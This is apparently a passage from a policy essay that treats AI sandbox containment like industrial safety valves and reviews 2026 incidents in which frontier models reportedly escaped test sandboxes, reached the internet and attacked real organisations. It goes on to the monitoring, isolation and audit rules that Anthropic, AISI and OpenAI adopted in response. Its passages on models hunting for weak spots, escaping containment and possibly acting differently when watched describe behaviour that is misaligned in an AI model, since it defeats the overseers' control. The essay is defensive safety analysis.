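For long intervals this estimate is too high, because a valve that has already stuck can't stick again. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). The table shows both values for a valve that sticks at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Time between tests | λT / 2 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.21 |

After five years without a test, a plant's valve fails about 1 time in 5, so it no longer counts as dependable, even though it is still installed and shown on the plant's drawings.

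Configuration mistakes in a sandbox behave somewhat like this. Someone changes a setting, the sandbox starts to leak, and nobody notices. If such mistakes happen once every ten years on average and engineers check the settings before each two-week run, the average probability of a leak from this cause is about 0.002.

### Why a sandbox isn't like a valve

The formula assumes that emergencies occur independently of faults in the safeguard. A stuck safety valve doesn't make a tank start to overfill, but a model may look for the weak spot in its containment. Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible ways out and one is open. A program that strays into one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out, but a model that tries 500 different ones has a 1 in 2 chance.

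Models also improve between tests. A flaw may have been in the sandbox from the start but done no harm because no earlier model could exploit it. The risk then jumps when a stronger model is used, instead of growing steadily as it does in the formula. For the same reason, even a recent test doesn't reset the risk if it used a weaker model.

It therefore makes more sense to repeat the test whenever the model, the settings or the connected services change than to repeat it once a year. A developer also needs some idea of how much better a new model is at escaping. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark AISI introduced in March 2026, measures whether AI agents can break out of sandboxes. A low score wouldn't show that a particular sandbox is sound, but a sharp rise from one model to the next would be a good reason to stop relying on old tests.

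### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

After its models attacked real organisations from another company's test machines, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These require that the test sandbox connect only to the model by default, and that testers verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

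As a routine step before a run, the testers should also have the model look for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is the most relevant kind of attack test. People should supervise it closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Another condition is that testers write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox fails to block access, so the prompt is more independent of the sandbox, in the process engineer's sense of the word.

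Finally, a monitor with a list of the permitted targets should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes beyond those targets. These practices would probably have prevented the incidents or cut them short. But Anthropic doesn't describe how it will check that its partners follow them. Without checks, a partner's lapse could go unnoticed, just as a flaw in an untested sandbox could.

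The practices also omit checking whether invented names belong to real organisations. Irregular, which supplied the test environments, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it wrongly believed a fictional company name in one test didn't belong to any real organisation. Looking up each name would take minutes and would help if the isolation failed.

### AISI reverses a default

After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. It called this the first phase of the work.

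Staff now have to justify internet access each time, so a stronger model no longer gets its predecessor's access by default. This may be the most useful change, but staff could start reusing old justifications, much as users approve permission prompts without reading them.

AISI also adopted the principle that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries. This addresses AISI's earlier reliance on safety training.

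### OpenAI's second leak

In August, OpenAI began requiring monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the class of Astra, which is more powerful, the rule covers all tool use. Teams setting up a new test therefore no longer have to remember to ask for monitoring. OpenAI also built network controls so that a break-in at one service wouldn't, by itself, give a model access to the internet.

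A real breach soon tested the rules. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer while it hardened and attacked its research environments. In September, a model in training got onto the internet anyway because of a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

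This is probably the best argument for keeping a monitor on a sandbox even after people have worked hard to secure it. It is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July attack, in which the new monitoring had the benefit of hindsight and raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape.

A fast model can still do a lot in eighteen minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, warned after AISI's incident that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Anthropic's new classifier is meant to block an escape attempt before the model's command runs, which is safer if the classifier detects the attempt.

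### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI published the guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers would attack their sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model being contained, after checking that this is safe. They would also attack every service the model could reach, including any like the package server. A serious monitoring alert would pause the run automatically. Developers would store transcripts so that nobody, including the model, could alter them.

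If OpenAI follows these guidelines, it will partly answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start their safety cases too late. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced model. They call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Ideally, he would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when something prevents it. Incident records would then show how often a model had tried to get out and failed, which would make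 a clean record more informative.

By 18 November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July attack showed why OpenAI shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. The company now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

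At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. It relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls around the model after that. This is sensible, since a product without access to anything outside its sandbox would have little use. But a reviewer who overrates one layer can accept less protection from another. Layers-of-protection analysis allows the same trade-off, but analysts must base the credit they give each layer on tests.

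The table matches the main rules to the failures they address.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: verify isolation and have the model try to escape | False belief in containment | The real run lasts longer than the trial |
| Anthropic: controls that stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | Removal of a safeguard | Someone removes it on purpose |
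| AISI: justify internet access each time | Riskier work | The justification becomes routine |
| OpenAI: monitor reasoning above a set level of capability | Delay in adding a safeguard | Nobody yet knows how capable a new model is |
| OpenAI: unalterable transcripts | False belief in a clean record | Nobody reads them |
| OpenAI: safety review before each stage | Riskier work | Reviewers overrate one layer |

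Deliberate removal of safeguards gets the least attention. A simple remedy would be to require anyone who wants to switch off a safeguard to show which tested layer covers the same failures and to set an expiry date for the exception.

### Whether fixed minimums spoil the measurement

One objection is that strict rules defeat the purpose of a capability evaluation. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* presents the argument that an overly closed test environment can hide what a model can do. A company might then release a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests.

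Classifiers that block hacking would distort a test of hacking skill, so the fixed minimum set of safeguards for such tests shouldn't include them. Passive monitoring interferes much less, because it leaves the model's tools, instructions and time unchanged. A monitor that can also end a run affects the score only when it does so, and once the model has started attacking other people's systems, the run is no longer a fair measure of its skill on the assigned target.

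A model might behave differently if it noticed the monitor. Developers can reduce this risk by running the monitor outside the sandbox, but probably can't eliminate it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures.

Cutting off the internet has a more serious drawback, because human attackers use it to look things up and download tools. Diario TI describes a compromise in which testers begin with simulated networks and copies of real services, then allow access to approved destinations with decoy data. They would connect a model to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a person approving its sensitive actions. Anthropic similarly allows for internet access if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned targets.

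Developers could measure how much a restriction hinders work by running the same harmless tasks with and without it, though they would have to be careful about applying the result elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make sure evaluation results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. This is a reason to want realistic tests and an equally strong reason to doubt that a sandbox will hold in untested conditions.

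### Who checks

Most of these rules are promises the organisations made about their own conduct. In late September, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that evaluators work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest.

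Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's, illustrates the last problem. The consulting firm already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The article also reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but a finding that stops a profitable model would be awkward for both companies.

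California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce serious risks. Neither law sets a test that a sandbox must pass before a developer relies on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with both laws in mind, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. It is unclear whether this includes a hacking test on an unreleased model.

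Technical standards may come first. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. AISI's ability to check new models is uncertain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House asked both companies in September not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them.

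On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor the model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Common limits would make it easier for a company with reckless rivals to be cautious. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce them, and would let the limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows. This would be a reasonable way to decide when riskier work is acceptable if that confidence came from tests, but the rule would permit more dangerous work because of misplaced trust if it came from a few months without incidents.

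Contracts could help sooner than any of this. A commentary in SC Media notes that OpenAI had also disclosed an incident in a test run with Irregular, and that Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same underlying problem in one test scenario. One supplier's mistake was a common-cause failure for several companies. The commentary proposes that customers demand a dated record of every run, showing the network access and safeguards actually in force. The supplier would also have to warn every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The run records would also give researchers some of the data on ordinary tests that they need to study how trust in a sandbox affects other safeguards.
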